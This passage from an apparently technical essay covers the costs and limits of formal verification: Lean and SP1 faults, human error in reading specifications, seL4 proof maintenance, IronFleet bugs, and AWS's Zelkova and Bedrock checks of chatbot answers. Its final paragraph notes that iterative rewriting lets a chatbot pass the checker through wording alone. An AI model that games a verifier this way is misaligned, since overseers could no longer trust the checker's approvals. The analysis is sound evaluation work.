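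It also found a buffer overflow in the Lean runtime, the code that supports every Lean program as it runs. To store *n* bytes, the runtime reserves 24 + *n* bytes. If a file's stated size is 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes, the largest number that fits in 64 bits, the sum wraps around to 23. The program then tries to read a huge amount of data into 23 bytes of memory. A crafted ZIP file of only 156 bytes triggers the fault, which was in every version of Lean 4 up to then.

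As Gunton points out, people have to trust the Lean runtime only if they execute a Lean program, so the post's claim that every Lean proof assumes the runtime is correct seems too strong. Users of lean-zip do this, but nobody runs the SP1 theorems. A fault in a shared foundation affects only the users who depend on the faulty part, which is one more reason to keep lists like Gunton's.

Specifications can be wrong as well. In February 2026 Cryspen, the company behind libcrux, set out its trust assumptions in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* and wrote that nobody had found a bug in the verified code. Symbolic Software replied that it had found three, two in the mathematical specification of ML-KEM, a standard method for agreeing on secret keys, and one in a correctness proof that Cryspen's documentation described as complete. The two firms were quarrelling openly by then, so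 neither is a neutral source.

### Whether reuse tests the model

Each new program is a chance to notice that the model is wrong. Suppose the machine model contains one mistake, and each new program has a 1% chance of exposing it while Claude works on the proof. The chance that the mistake is still hidden after 239 programs is

$$0.99^{239}\approx 0.09$$

If *q* is the chance that a program exposes the mistake, about 1/*q* programs receive certificates before somebody finds it, here 100. If *d* is the chance that the mistake makes a certificate false, the expected number of false certificates by then is about

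$$\frac{d}{q}$$

With *d* at one in 500, that is 0.2, however many programs eventually use the model. Ten thousand later programs would benefit from the correction without adding any false certificates, which is a good reason to share the model.

It works only if *q* is above zero, and *q* may be zero for the most dangerous mistakes. If the model wrongly allows an ordinary memory read to fail, Claude cannot prove that a correct program is safe, and somebody investigates. But if the model leaves out a failure that real chips do produce, the proof succeeds and nobody has a reason to investigate. False certificates then accumulate with use until something fails in practice, as in the case where the engineers narrowed the grid's demand range too far.

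Ordinary use also rarely tests unusual cases. People ran Lean programs for years without reporting the overflow, because hardly anyone asks for 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes. Gunton notes that compilers almost never produce the jump that SP1 gets wrong. People found both faults quickly once they deliberately tried strange inputs. An attacker would try such inputs, and a strong planner might too.

All 239 test programs run in a single thread, so none could reveal a mistake in how the model treats two threads sharing memory. The xv6 kernel relies on shared memory and also on many machine features that application programs never use, and its verification did turn up a fault in the standard model. Adding a different kind of program would probably test a model better than adding another hundred of the same kind.

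In *Escaping the Quicksand*, a draft from July 2026, Sewell and Pichon-Pharabod recommend a more direct test, in which a computer runs the specification to check whether it allows the recorded behavior of a real chip. Like replaying recorded days on a grid model, this can catch a model that allows too little, which proof attempts miss. It also raises *q* without adding certificates, so it lowers *d/q*. They also support the case for reuse, observing that people learn to phrase a specification well only when they try to use it and connect it to others.

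When a fault in the machine model turns up late, the programs and their proofs still exist, so engineers can correct the model, re-check everything and re-prove what fails. Kaashoek and Zeldovich have since moved their entire development from Rocq to Lean, which suggests that redoing even 1.6 million lines of proof is now practical. The grid operator could also correct its model and then re-check and repair its standing emergency plans, but it would be too late to change last March's five-minute plans, which have already taken effect.

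### From processors to power grids

A processor is unusually easy to audit. Engineers design RISC-V chips to meet a written standard, so if a chip and the model disagree, the chip may be at fault, and its maker can correct the next version. If a transformer disagrees with the grid model, the model is wrong, and no standards body can define correct behaviour for electricity traders. A processor also behaves the same way however many programs rely on the model, whereas battery owners learn to trade against the planner.

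Even for computers, good models have been expensive. Sewell and Pichon-Pharabod write that each existing success took a substantial group many years, and that somebody must then maintain the result indefinitely. They estimate that proper foundations for computing would cost hundreds of millions of dollars, more than a typical ARIA programme. No single company would gain enough to justify paying for them, although industry as a whole could easily afford to.

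One part of the Anthropic study is closer to the grid's situation. The team generated an interpreter for a subset of the programming language Python, along with a proof that it matches a formal account of CPython, the standard implementation. Because the target was an existing program, quirks included, the researchers tested the match by running more than 1.7 million random programs on both. The results agreed in 99.95% of cases, and the remaining disagreements, about 850, were all known edge cases. A grid operator would need 16 years of five-minute records to make as many comparisons, and the grid would have changed a good deal in that time.

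The drop in the effort needed to write proofs may carry over to power grids better than the audits do. Theorems about a grid involve continuous quantities such as current and frequency, and these projects don't test whether AI can prove those as easily. Still, they suggest that an operator with a sound model might soon have enough certificates.

The benefit of sharing will be harder to reproduce with a model of a regional grid. When Kaashoek and Zeldovich corrected the Sail model, everyone who uses it could adopt the correction. A model of one regional grid has only one user, and its plans are even more alike than the fuzz tests. Operators could still share models of components. If ten of them used the same description of a common type of transformer, it would be tested in ten climates, and the first operator to go through a very hot summer might find a mistake that also affects the other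 nine.

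## Measured costs of reviewing specifications and maintaining proofs

An operator that adopts a neighbour's corrected transformer model still has to pay someone to read the correction, and perhaps to repair the proofs that relied on the old version. Several experiments have measured how often human reviewers make mistakes. Until recently, people also did the proving, and the developers of the seL4 kernel kept unusually good records of how much work it took to prove the kernel correct and then to change it.

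### How well people read formal statements

Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, tested whether people can tell if a formal specification is safe. They showed 62 adults a simple game of capture the flag and sets of rules for the blue team's robots, written in signal temporal logic, a notation for what must happen and when. Participants had to decide whether every plan that obeyed the rules would win, some plans could obey them and still lose, or no plan could obey them. Each participant judged 30 of 60 cases and earned a $5 fee plus 67 cents for each correct answer.

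On average, participants were right 45% of the time. Half of the specifications were valid, so approving every one without reading it would have scored about 50%. Participants approved too readily, so they were usually right about the valid specifications and usually wrong about those that let the blue team lose. Siu and colleagues suspect that many people stopped looking once they had found one winning plan. An auditor would make the same mistake by confirming that a grid specification accepts ordinary safe days without searching for dangerous days that it also accepts.

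Translating the symbols into English made no measurable difference, although participants preferred it. Familiarity with formal methods correlated only weakly with the score (0.28), and the 13 participants with that familiarity were as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

Most of these people had no training, and all of them were new to the task. Power engineers reading a power model would know the subject far better. But training does not remove the problem. *Little Tricky Logic* (2022) describes a multi-year study of linear temporal logic, a related notation. The participants included students on a logic course and researchers who had used the notation before. They made errors in turning formulas into English, turning English into formulas, and judging whether a sequence of events satisfies a formula. Some ignored the operators for "always" and "at some point", or added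 them by accident. In a grid model, replacing "always" with "at some point" changes "the line's load always stays below its limit" to "the line's load is below its limit at some point", which an overloaded line can satisfy. Participants did better at reading formulas than at writing them, which is mildly encouraging for auditors, who mainly need to read them.

Whether extra reviewers help depends on the voting rule. Suppose each reviewer independently spots 40% of unsafe changes. If the operator follows the majority of three reviewers, it catches 35%, fewer than with one reviewer. If any of the three can block a change, it catches 78%. Suppose also that one in 20 of the grid's quarterly revisions is unsafe, and that each unsafe revision goes unnoticed for about four months, half of the 8.5-month interval between re-audits. If an unnoticed fault costs £20 million a year, the expected loss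 is about £850,000 a year with one reviewer and about £306,000 with three who can each veto a change. The two extra reviewers are worth having if together they cost less than £136,000 per revision. That is a generous budget, but three engineers with the same training would miss many of the same things, and each veto of a sound revision takes up time.

### Errors that experts leave behind

Formal statements of mathematics problems can contain many errors, even though reviewers can compare them with the original problems. miniF2F is a collection of school and competition problems translated into formal languages, and researchers have used it for years to compare AI provers. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) reports errors in about 40% of its formal statements. Most of the problems were also simplified, so a proof no longer showed the ability the problem was meant to test. Heavy reuse had not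 removed these flaws, probably because the checker accepts a valid proof even when the problem is mistranslated.

AI translators make the same kind of errors. Lean experts sorted the failures of three translators by hand. Wrong, missing or incomplete statements made up 57% of Kimina-Autoformalizer's failures. Such a statement can go into a certificate if Lean accepts it.

Shuvendu Lahiri of Microsoft Research explains in *Intent Formalization* (2026) that specifications are hard to check because only the user can judge whether they are right. Developers can only test a program against its specification. In his example, an AI wrote a specification for a program that finds the elements two lists have in common. It required that everything in the result appear in both lists and that nothing appear twice. Expert reviewers rated it "strong", but a program that always returns an empty list satisfies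 it, because the specification doesn't require the shared elements to appear in the result.

Lahiri's group found that error with an automatic test. The test checks that the specification accepts known correct answers, then alters those answers and counts how many of the wrong ones it rejects. Over the whole evaluation, the test found three specifications that experts had mislabelled and two that were inconsistent because of copying errors. A grid operator could similarly alter the recorded days that it replays, for instance by putting 1,100 MW on a line rated at 1,000 MW. A specification that still accepts the altered day is too weak. The quality of the test depends on the alterations, which Lahiri warns have to resemble mistakes that people and AI systems really make.

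Asking the user about well-chosen cases also works. A tool called TiCoder generates several candidate programs for a request, looks for inputs on which they disagree, and asks the user which output is right. In a study of 15 professional developers, the share of AI-written programs that they judged correctly rose from 40% to 84%. For the request to protect the hospital's supply during repairs, such a tool might ask whether the hospital may run on its own generator for ten minutes. A control-room operator would find that question much easier than a formula. The study was small and used short benchmark problems, and about one judgement in six was still wrong with the tool.

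Lahiri lists changes to existing software as an open problem. A specification of a change has to state what should change and be consistent with everything that should stay the same. Revising a world model poses the same difficulty.

### Where faults remained in verified systems

Checking the specification is only part of an audit. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, 2017) looked for bugs in three research systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, whose developers had proved them correct. Each system is meant to keep data consistent across several servers even when the network is unreliable. The team read the code and specifications, and ran the systems while repeating, reordering and dropping messages.

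A search lasting more than eight months found 16 bugs, none of them in the protocols the servers use to coordinate. The developers had verified these protocols, which are notoriously difficult to implement. Mature systems without proofs have many bugs in such protocols, so the proofs had been effective.

| Location of the bug | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code between the verified program and the operating system | 11 | Chapar assumed a reliable network but used one that can repeat messages, so old data could overwrite new |
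| Verification tools | 3 | IronFleet's build program reported success when the prover had crashed |
| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's specification did not require the server to carry out each request only once |

The 11 bugs in the first row are the closest thing in software to a wrong world model. The proofs were valid if the network never repeated a message and requests always arrived in one piece, but neither assumption held in the real systems. A grid model could fail in the same way by assuming that meter readings always arrive in order.

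IronFleet's specification bug was harder to see because the program did prevent repeated requests. To show that the specification did not require this, Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines of code to switch off the protection, and the altered program still passed verification. The developers replied that, as they understood it, the property they had proved did not include this protection, and they added a comment to the code. Both groups were experts reading the same specification.

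A team that reviewed only the specifications could have caught at most two of the 16 bugs. But the faulty parts typically came to a few hundred lines, out of about 108,000 for the three systems, so auditors know where to concentrate. Fonseca and colleagues also built a test kit that detects 13 of the 16. Since they built it after finding the bugs, that figure probably overstates how well it would do on new ones. One of its methods disables random pieces of a program and checks whether verification still succeeds. Rediscovering the IronFleet gap this way took between 18 and 8,015 attempts on average, depending on the function targeted, so the work suits a machine better than a person.

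The search took eight months for three systems, or between 11 and 12 weeks each, which gives some idea of how long a thorough search takes. It began after the developers had finished and published their proofs.

### What seL4 cost

seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls which programs may use which resources. Its developers proved that 8,700 lines of C behave exactly as a formal specification requires. Writers usually put the cost at 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* (2025), a blog post about misleading statistics, corrects both figures. The 20 person-years include reusable tools and libraries, and the work on seL4 itself took 11. The 200,000 lines include proofs that software generated, and people wrote 165,000.

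*Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein and colleagues, 2014) reports that writing the kernel's most abstract specification, about 4,900 lines, took four person-months, while the proofs took 132 (11 person-years). The team estimated that verifying a second kernel with the same tools and methods would take about six person-years of proof work, a little over half as much. The whole project cost $362 per line of code, compared with an industry rule of thumb of $1,000 a line for a conventional certification that gives less assurance.

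Most of the proof work went into more than 150 invariants, which are facts that must be true before and after every kernel operation. One is that a reference always points to an object of the expected type. Invariants took 80% of the effort in the first and larger stage of the proof. They also make changes take a lot of work, because a new operation must preserve all of them, including those with no obvious connection to it.

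Once the developers had the main proof, they could build on it with comparatively little work. They took 7.4 person-months to prove that no program can alter data without permission, by reasoning about the abstract specification instead of the C code. They estimate that working directly on the code would have taken about ten times as long. A proof that programs cannot read one another's secrets took 40.7 person-months, and they thought a direct proof would need at least 20 person-years. Reuse saved work overall, although 18.5 of the 40.7 person-months went on changing the specification and repairing the earlier proofs to match.

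### How much of the work a change repeats

The team also recorded how much effort later changes took. The first four shares in this table are relative to the 11 person-years. For the last two, the developers compared the effort for the change with their effort up to then.

| Change to seL4 | Work to prove it again | Share of the original proof work |
|---|---|---|
| Local optimisation that took a day to write | 2–3 days | 0.1% |
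| New system call that combines existing ones | Under a week | Under 0.2% |
| Faster route for common messages | 5 person-months | 4% |
| Making the specification deterministic | 18.5 person-months | 14% |
| Single-use permissions for replying to messages | About 1 person-year | 17% |
| Interrupts, page tables and address spaces | 1.5–2 person-years | 32% |

For proof work, *f* is well under 1% for a small change, about 15% for a change to something that many proofs rely on, and about 30% for a large feature that touches everything. The 32% includes proofs about new code, since the feature enlarged the kernel's prototype by 37% and altered another 12% of it.

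The single-use permissions show that the size of a change can be a poor predictor of the proof work it requires. They altered less than 5% of the code. The kernel had previously created and deleted permissions only under carefully controlled conditions, but the new feature did both in the middle of sending a message. Several assumptions in the old proofs were false on the new code paths, so the team had to revise invariants and prove them again for the whole kernel. For a power grid, retiring the heavy turbines that steady its frequency would be a similar change.

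Researchers have also tried to predict proof effort from the size of a specification. Staples, Kolanski and colleagues (2013) found that the length of a formal specification grows in proportion to the length of the code. *Productivity for proof engineering* (2014) reports a strong linear relationship between effort and lines of proof across nine seL4-related projects. Matichuk, Murray and colleagues (2015), in *Empirical Study Towards a Leading Indicator for Cost of Formal Software Verification*, found that proof length grows with the square of the size of the statement being proved.

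The newsletter article *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* concludes from these findings that proof effort grows with the square of code size. If a 10,000-line kernel takes eight person-years, Linux, at 40 million lines, would take 128 million person-years. This conclusion goes further than the evidence supports. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Trustworthy Systems*, caution that the three studies did not measure quite the same things, and that a wider survey found the square relationship in only about 50 of 200 collections of proofs, mostly those about software. Under the square law, enlarging the seL4 kernel by 37% should have raised the total proof effort by 88%, but it rose by only 32%. The law seems to predict the effort of proving one large statement better than the effort of extending a project.

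It does give a reason to divide a model into parts. If proving a specification of size *S* costs a multiple of *S*², then proving *k* separate parts costs

$$k\left(\frac{S}{k}\right)^2=\frac{S^2}{k}$$

times the same multiple. The grid's 40 regions would cut the proof work to a fortieth, before counting the cost of proving that the parts fit together. *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification*, which gives this argument, calls it vastly oversimplified and doubts that it would help seL4, where almost everything connects to everything else.

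These shares measure proving, whereas the *f* in the cost formula measures auditing. The reviewers of the single-use permissions had to read at least the 5% that changed. If they had also reread everything whose proof broke, they would have repeated about 17%. If the grid has three small revisions a year and one of this kind, revisions would add about £1.07 to the cost of a plan at 5% and about £3.35 at 17%, compared with £19.03 if a quarter of the audit is repeated every quarter. These estimates are much more favorable to the amortization argument than the invented figures were. They are also optimistic about how the operator would behave. Seven lines were enough to remove a guarantee from IronFleet, and an operator who sets the review budget by the number of edited lines would hardly look at such a change.

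Having to maintain proofs can also discourage improvements. In 2014 the fastest unverified version of seL4 could pass a message in 188 processor cycles, while the verified version took 227. Klein and colleagues explained that they could have verified the faster code, but each further optimisation was worth less and still took work to verify. A grid operator might likewise put off small improvements to its model because each one triggers a review, leaving the planner with a slightly outdated model.

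### Repairs by AI

Proof repair means adapting an existing proof to a changed program or specification. At seL4, people did this by hand. The proofs have kept growing, reaching more than 600,000 lines by 2017, and Klein and colleagues (2017) wrote that they had studied only the initial development, not yet the maintenance.

AI has since taken over much of this work in some projects, including the repairs to the CertiGC and two-tank proofs. Moving the xv6 proofs from Rocq to Lean was a larger job. These are individual projects, so they are better evidence that large repairs are possible than of how often repairs fail.

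The speeds of the two projects can still be compared roughly. The original xv6 proof took 102 days and ran to 1.6 million lines, or about 15,700 lines a day. The seL4 team wrote about 15,000 lines per person-year. A teaching kernel is simpler than seL4, and AI-written proofs are often long-winded. But even if each AI-written line counted for only a tenth as much as a hand-written one, a day of the xv6 project would match about five weeks of one person's work on seL4. *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* gave the automatic provers of April 2025 "a snowball's chance in hell" of soon handling something as complex as seL4. That remark was about solvers that work without a human-written proof, not language models that write such proofs, as in the xv6 project.

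At that rate, the person-year of repairs for the single-use permissions would take about ten days. If those repairs were 100 times faster than by hand, they would take half a week.

### Whether review becomes the main cost

In *Prediction*, the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann (2025) expected AI to bring formal verification into ordinary software development. He thought proofs would be fully automatic within a few years, after which "the challenge will move to correctly defining the specification". He did not expect this to be very difficult, since writing a specification is far quicker than writing a proof by hand. He also thought AI could help by translating between formal and ordinary language, and that the risk of losing subtleties in translation was manageable. The experiments on reading specifications suggest he was too hopeful about that risk, at least for reviewers who get no help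 beyond the translation.

In seL4, where people did all the work, the abstract specification took about 3% of the combined work on specification and proof. If proofs took a tenth as much work, the specification's share would be 23%. The two would take equal work if proof work fell by a factor of 33, and at a factor of 100 the specification would be three-quarters of the total. The forecast in the newsletter article was a speed-up of three to ten times over the next few years without a major effort. The xv6 project and the proofs by Anthropic and Theorem suggest that this was too low.

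For a revision, whether review takes longer than proof repair depends on how thorough the review is. If the single-use permissions changed 5% of seL4's abstract specification, or about 245 lines, a person reading 50 lines an hour would finish in five hours. That is less than the half-week that proof repair would take even after a hundredfold saving. A search as thorough as the one by Fonseca and colleagues, at 11 weeks per system, would take many times longer than the repair. When proof repair is this fast, review becomes the largest part of the work only for organisations that review thoroughly, so an operator who finds that review is still a small part may be reviewing too little.

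For the grid, human judgement was the main cost from the start. If proofs became free, the operator would save at most 50p of the £26.28 that each plan costs.

Some formal-methods researchers think people exaggerate how hard specifications are to get right. The post *Funding Formal Methods for the Cyberpocalypse* argues that finding out what existing software should do is "an enormous" problem, because much of the knowledge is in old emails and discussions, and even the people who run the software may not know. Adam Chlipala, a researcher the post mentions, replied that this will not matter much in the long run. He argued that when a proof covers a whole system, only the outermost specification needs human judgement, since a mistake in the specification of an internal part makes the larger proof fail. Instead of reconstructing the requirements of one old control program in a nuclear power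 plant, he would have AI redesign the plant around a simple requirement to produce electricity safely. Another commenter gave the example of a sandbox, a sealed environment for untrusted programs, where one sentence can state the requirement that no program inside can write to a file outside.

seL4's history supports this up to a point. During the first stage, the proof effort led the team to make about 300 changes to the abstract specification and 200 to the more detailed one below it. About half of these related to bugs, and the rest made the proof easier. Attempting the proofs was therefore also a way of auditing the specifications, and AI could do a great deal more of it. Klein and colleagues also recommend proving a few short, standard properties of a long specification, so that people can put their trust in those instead of in thousands of lines.

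But the commenter's sandbox is easy to specify only "if you have a model of the machine", and an end-to-end proof does not test that model. The proof that programs on seL4 cannot read one another's secrets has this kind of gap. Programs can sometimes leak information through how long an operation takes, and none of the kernel's formal models includes time, so the proof gives almost no protection against such leaks. The developers understood processors well enough to recognize this gap, and they documented it. For a grid, the one-sentence requirement might be that no line ever overheats. Proving this would expose a mistake in the battery controller's specification, but not a wrong rating that the engineers had entered for the cable.

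## Amazon's reuse of formal models in daily service

Amazon decides what its access policies mean, whereas engineers can only estimate how much current a cable will carry. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, has a formal model of the policy language and uses it in about a billion solver queries a day. A newer AWS service checks chatbots' answers against rules extracted from a company's documents. Both services reuse one audit across many outputs, but the newer one uses language models to translate every answer into logic, and each translation can be wrong.

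### Turning access policies into formulas

AWS customers write access policies to control who may use their files and other resources. A policy is a list of statements that each allow or deny certain people a certain action on certain resources. AWS grants a request only if some "allow" statement matches it and no "deny" statement does. A statement near the end can cancel one near the beginning, so the statements must be checked together, and there are far too many possible requests to test each one.

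In *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT*, Backes, Bolignano and colleagues describe Zelkova, a tool AWS built to analyze access policies. It translates a policy into a formula that is true for exactly the requests the policy allows. An SMT solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula true, then reasons about all requests at once.

In their example, a university course keeps an exam and its answers in one folder. Under policy *X*, students may read the exam, and teaching assistants may read both files. Under policy *Y*, everyone may read the whole folder, except that students may not read the answers. With *p* for the person, *r* for the file, and reading as the only action, the formulas are

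$$X:\ (p=\text{student}\wedge r=\text{exam})\ \vee\ \big(p=\text{assistant}\wedge r\in\{\text{exam},\text{answers}\}\big)$$

$$Y:\ (r\in\text{folder})\ \wedge\ \neg\,(p=\text{student}\wedge r=\text{answers})$$

The solver checks whether *X* allows anything that *Y* forbids by searching for a request that makes *X* true and *Y* false. None exists, so *X* is at most as permissive as *Y*. In the other direction, the solver easily finds a request, such as a stranger reading the answers, because *Y* blocks students but leaves the folder open to everyone else.

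Zelkova's result covers every possible request, so it doesn't depend on an assumption like a grid plan's about which lines are in service. The translation is also done by an ordinary program that treats every policy the same way, so once experts have checked how it handles a wildcard, for example, their work applies to every policy that contains one. Some details are easy to get wrong. One condition in the policy language restricts the source of a message only if the request names a source, so a policy that seems to accept messages from one sender also accepts them from anyone who leaves the source out. Zelkova marks that policy as open to the world. It returns "unknown" if a policy contains a construct it can't handle.

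Customers share the specification as well as the model. AWS's engineers concluded that ordinary users would not write specifications, so they supplied one, "this policy does not allow public access", which requires no further information from the customer. D'Antoni, Gacek and colleagues (2024) explain in *Projective model counting for IP addresses in access control policies* that a policy counts as public if, among other conditions, it admits more than a set number of internet addresses. When a customer who has blocked public access tries to attach a new policy to stored files, the storage service consults Zelkova before accepting it. Zelkova checks a policy the same way whether a person or an AI wrote it.

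For questions that a general rule can't settle, another AWS service uses Zelkova to list the outsiders who have access, and a person decides whether each entry is intended. The list errs toward including too many people. In one example it includes everyone in an organisation, although the policy denies some of them access, because an exact entry would be harder to read.

### Changing a service that answers a billion queries a day

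In 2018 Zelkova ran between a few million and tens of millions of times a day, and it answered 99% of questions within 160 milliseconds. Solver queries grew from a thousand a day to a billion within five years. Robert Jones, an AWS scientist, also gave the figure of a billion a day in a June 2026 talk, according to SAtRes' *Visiting Armin Biere and Robert Jones* (2026). One customer question can produce many queries, so the number of questions is smaller. If auditing the translation had cost £2 million, like the invented grid audit, each query's share of the cost would be about 0.0005p after one year, and the share for a question that took a thousand queries would be about half a penny.

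The volume of queries makes the solvers hard to replace. Zelkova sends each query to several solvers and uses the first answer that arrives. When AWS wanted to replace the solver CVC4 with its successor, cvc5, engineers compared the two on about 15,000 queries. cvc5 answered some queries that CVC4 could not finish in 30 seconds, but ran out of time on others that CVC4 could solve. If no solver finishes, the storage service assumes that the policy is public and blocks access. A customer who had changed nothing could then lose access to their files, or to their home if the policy controlled a smart lock.

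The engineers fixed that fault in cvc5, but CVC4 was still about twice as fast on many easy queries, so they kept both. According to NWQuantum's *How academic collaboration delivers real-world security to Amazon customers*, Clark Barrett of Stanford, who leads the work on cvc5, estimates that a code change helps 80% of the time and hurts 20%. Adding a solver instead of replacing one preserves the earlier answers, but it enlarges the trusted base, because a wrong answer from any solver could arrive first. A forbidden request that a solver finds is easy to check, but a finding that none exists can be checked only if the solver supplies a proof. Better proofs were one reason AWS wanted cvc5.

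None of this required anyone to judge again what a policy means. Someone has to do that when AWS adds a feature to the policy language. AWS engineers describe updating the translation as slow, careful work, because it takes people who understand both AWS and solvers.

The model drifts little because Amazon owns the system being modelled. Only Amazon can change how policies are interpreted, so its engineers can update the model at the same time. The model could still disagree with the separate program that grants or refuses real requests, but Amazon can compare the two on as many requests as it likes, which a grid operator can't do with a power grid. Customers edit their policies constantly, but those policies are outputs, not part of the model. AWS analyses each policy again after an edit and periodically rechecks them all in case it missed a change. The definition of "public" is more likely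 to become outdated, because its threshold depends on how many addresses an ordinary organisation uses.

### From a company's document to a set of rules

The newer service, Automated Reasoning checks, is part of Bedrock, AWS's platform for AI applications. In the launch announcement, *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025), AWS offers "mathematically rigorous guarantees" that an AI's answers follow a company's rules. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (Bayless, Buliani and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and a later version (An, Bayless and colleagues) reports the results.

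A customer uploads a document such as a staff handbook. Software splits it into passages, and a language model finds the statements in each passage that can be expressed in logic. It writes them as rules about named variables, and repairs any rule with faulty syntax. The software then merges variables that seem to mean the same thing. A 274-page document produced 1,968 variables and 1,467 rules. A typical rule about parental leave is

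$$\text{fullTime}\ \wedge\ (\text{monthsOfService}>12)\ \Rightarrow\ \text{eligible}$$

AWS's *Troubleshoot and refine your Automated Reasoning policy* uses this rule to show how to repair a policy that omitted the length of service. The handbook in the example requires "12+ months", so an employee with exactly 12 months should qualify, but the repaired rule excludes that employee. Several people at AWS presumably read the page before it was published without correcting the error.

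Human review of the rules is optional. Reviewers can read them in logic or in stilted but reliable English that the software builds from templates. Automatic checks flag contradictory rules and unused variables. Since February 2026, according to AWS's *Automated Reasoning policies now include references to the source document* (2026), reviewers can also trace rules back to the original text, so a personnel manager who can't read formulas can compare the English rules with their source. Reviewers can test the rules by having a solver generate situations from them, in which case an unexpected result must come from a faulty rule. They can also write a realistic question and answer, in which case a failure may come from either the rules or the translation into logic.

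An and colleagues tried the review on the refund policy of the airline Ryanair, and it took "several person-hours". The policy says that passengers may get a refund after a five-hour delay, but not whether this includes those who flew anyway. It also denies refunds to people who missed a flight that operated, and lists exceptions, such as being denied boarding, only later in the document. The extracted rules missed that connection and contradicted one another. The team tested the rules before and after the review on 62 statements, 18 of which the checker should not have approved. The checker approved two of those 18 before the review and none afterwards, while its approvals of the 44 correct statements rose from 11 to 20.

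These results are encouraging, but the researchers had used about two-thirds of the tests, or similar ones, during the review. Even without that overlap, zero errors in 18 trials would be consistent with a true error rate of up to about 15%.

### Translating each answer

When an employee asks the company's chatbot a question, language models translate the question and the chatbot's answer into premises *P* and a claim *C*. Suppose a full-time employee with 18 months of service asks about parental leave, and the chatbot replies that they are eligible. The premises are full-time work and 18 months, and the claim is eligibility. A solver then checks the claim against the rules *R*. The verdict is Valid if the rules and premises imply the claim, written

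$$R\wedge P\models C$$

The table applies the parental-leave rule on its own to several exchanges.

| Verdict | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | The rules imply the claim | Full-time, 18 months, told they are eligible |
| Invalid | The rules imply the opposite | Full-time, 18 months, told they are not eligible |
| Satisfiable | The rules leave the matter open | Full-time, 3 months, told they are eligible |
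| Impossible | The premises contradict the rules or one another | Employee claims to be both full-time and part-time |
| Translation ambiguous | The translations disagree | One model turns "2 years" into 24 months, another into 2 |
| No translation | The rules have no variables for the subject | A question about the weather |

In the third row, leave after three months is probably against the handbook, but the extracted rule only makes some people eligible and excludes nobody. Unless reviewers add a rule that excludes people with shorter service, the checker cannot mark the answer Invalid.

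The logic is useful when several rules interact. In one test, a pensioner with $35.40 asked whether that was enough to enter a park in the low season, and the chatbot answered no. The ordinary senior discount brings the price to $35.75, but a visitor who buys $15 of credit for $9 pays only $35.34, despite getting a smaller discount. Two versions of Claude, acting as judges, approved the chatbot's answer. The solver found this cheaper combination and returned Satisfiable.

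The solver can reason only from the information it is given. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* gives the example of a student who uses a fake doctor's note to submit homework late. If no variable records whether a note is genuine, the verdict may be Valid. The checker also relies on an employee's own account of their employment, so someone who misremembers it can get a Valid verdict on a wrong answer. The service only reports its findings, so the customer's application must decide whether to block the answer.

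### What agreement between translations costs

To reduce translation errors, the service has three language models translate each exchange separately and uses a solver to test whether the translations mean the same thing. By default, all three must agree. An and colleagues measured the effect by checking 563 questions and answers about written policies three times each. Of the 1,689 decisions, 1,131 were about answers that deserved approval and 558 were about answers that did not. Nobody had reviewed the extracted rules.

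| Method | Correct answers approved | Faulty answers approved |
|---|---|---|
| One translation | 317 (28.0%) | 27 (4.8%) |
| At least two of three translations agree | 191 (16.9%) | 14 (2.5%) |
| All three translations agree | 169 (14.9%) | 10 (1.8%) |
| Three language models judge directly, all agree | 366 (32.4%) | 30 (5.4%) |

Requiring full agreement prevented 17 wrong approvals but lost 148 correct ones, nearly nine for each error avoided. With a single translation, the service does about as well as the panel of language models that judges answers without formal logic. Most of its advantage over the panel therefore comes from requiring full agreement.

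The paper reports over 99% soundness, which is the share of all decisions that are not wrong approvals, so a checker that rejected everything would score 100%. The strictest setting approved 179 answers, of which 10 (5.6%) were faulty. A real chatbot would probably give a smaller share of faulty answers than this test set contains. If 95% of its answers were correct and the checker approved correct and faulty answers at the same rates as in the test, about 0.6% of approvals would be wrong.

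If the three translations failed independently, each letting through 4.8% of faulty answers, all three would let through the same faulty answer about once in 9,000, but the measured rate was one in 56. Some of these errors must come from mistakes in the rules, which all three translations share. The language models probably also misread the same sentences in the same way, much like the related checkers in *VStress*.

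Other research also suggests that translation is the weak step. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) reports that language models write temporal logic with correct syntax more than 90% of the time but capture the intended meaning only 44% to 86% of the time, depending on how the system resolves ambiguities. In a language for planning problems, they capture it only 25% to 34% of the time. AWS uses a simpler notation than either, so its translators may do better.

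AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* calls the written descriptions of variables the most important factor in accurate translation. If the description of *monthsOfService* includes an instruction to convert years to months, the models are more likely to translate "2 years" as 24. Reviewers can check a description once and benefit from it in every later answer, so part of the translation problem moves into the shared audit. The rest remains because the models still interpret each employee's words afresh. If AWS replaced one of those models, a customer's verdicts could change even if nobody had changed the rules.

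### Where the money goes

An and colleagues correctly describe the cost of reviewing the rules as amortized over later checks, but it is a small part of the total. If a review takes eight hours at £50 an hour and the rules serve for 10,000 answers, the review costs 4p an answer. The larger cost comes from answers that don't get a Valid verdict, if a customer-service agent handles each one for £2. In tests on reviewed policies from six businesses, only 9% of answers passed at first. The chatbot then rewrote the failures using the solver's explanations, and after three rounds 46% had passed. At those rates, agents would cost £1.82 an answer without the rewriting and £1.08 with it, which is still 27 times the review cost per answer. Giving users some unapproved answers with a warning would save some of that money but increase the risk.

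The service also takes 5 to 15 seconds per answer on average, because it calls three language models. Zelkova usually needs less than 160 milliseconds.

Rewriting gives the chatbot repeated attempts to get past the checker, so an answer might pass because its wording suits the translators. A separate test with up to ten rounds included 14 questions that the documents could not answer. The service approved an answer to one of them, while the panel of language models approved answers to nine. That is a good result, though the chatbot was not trying to deceive the checker.

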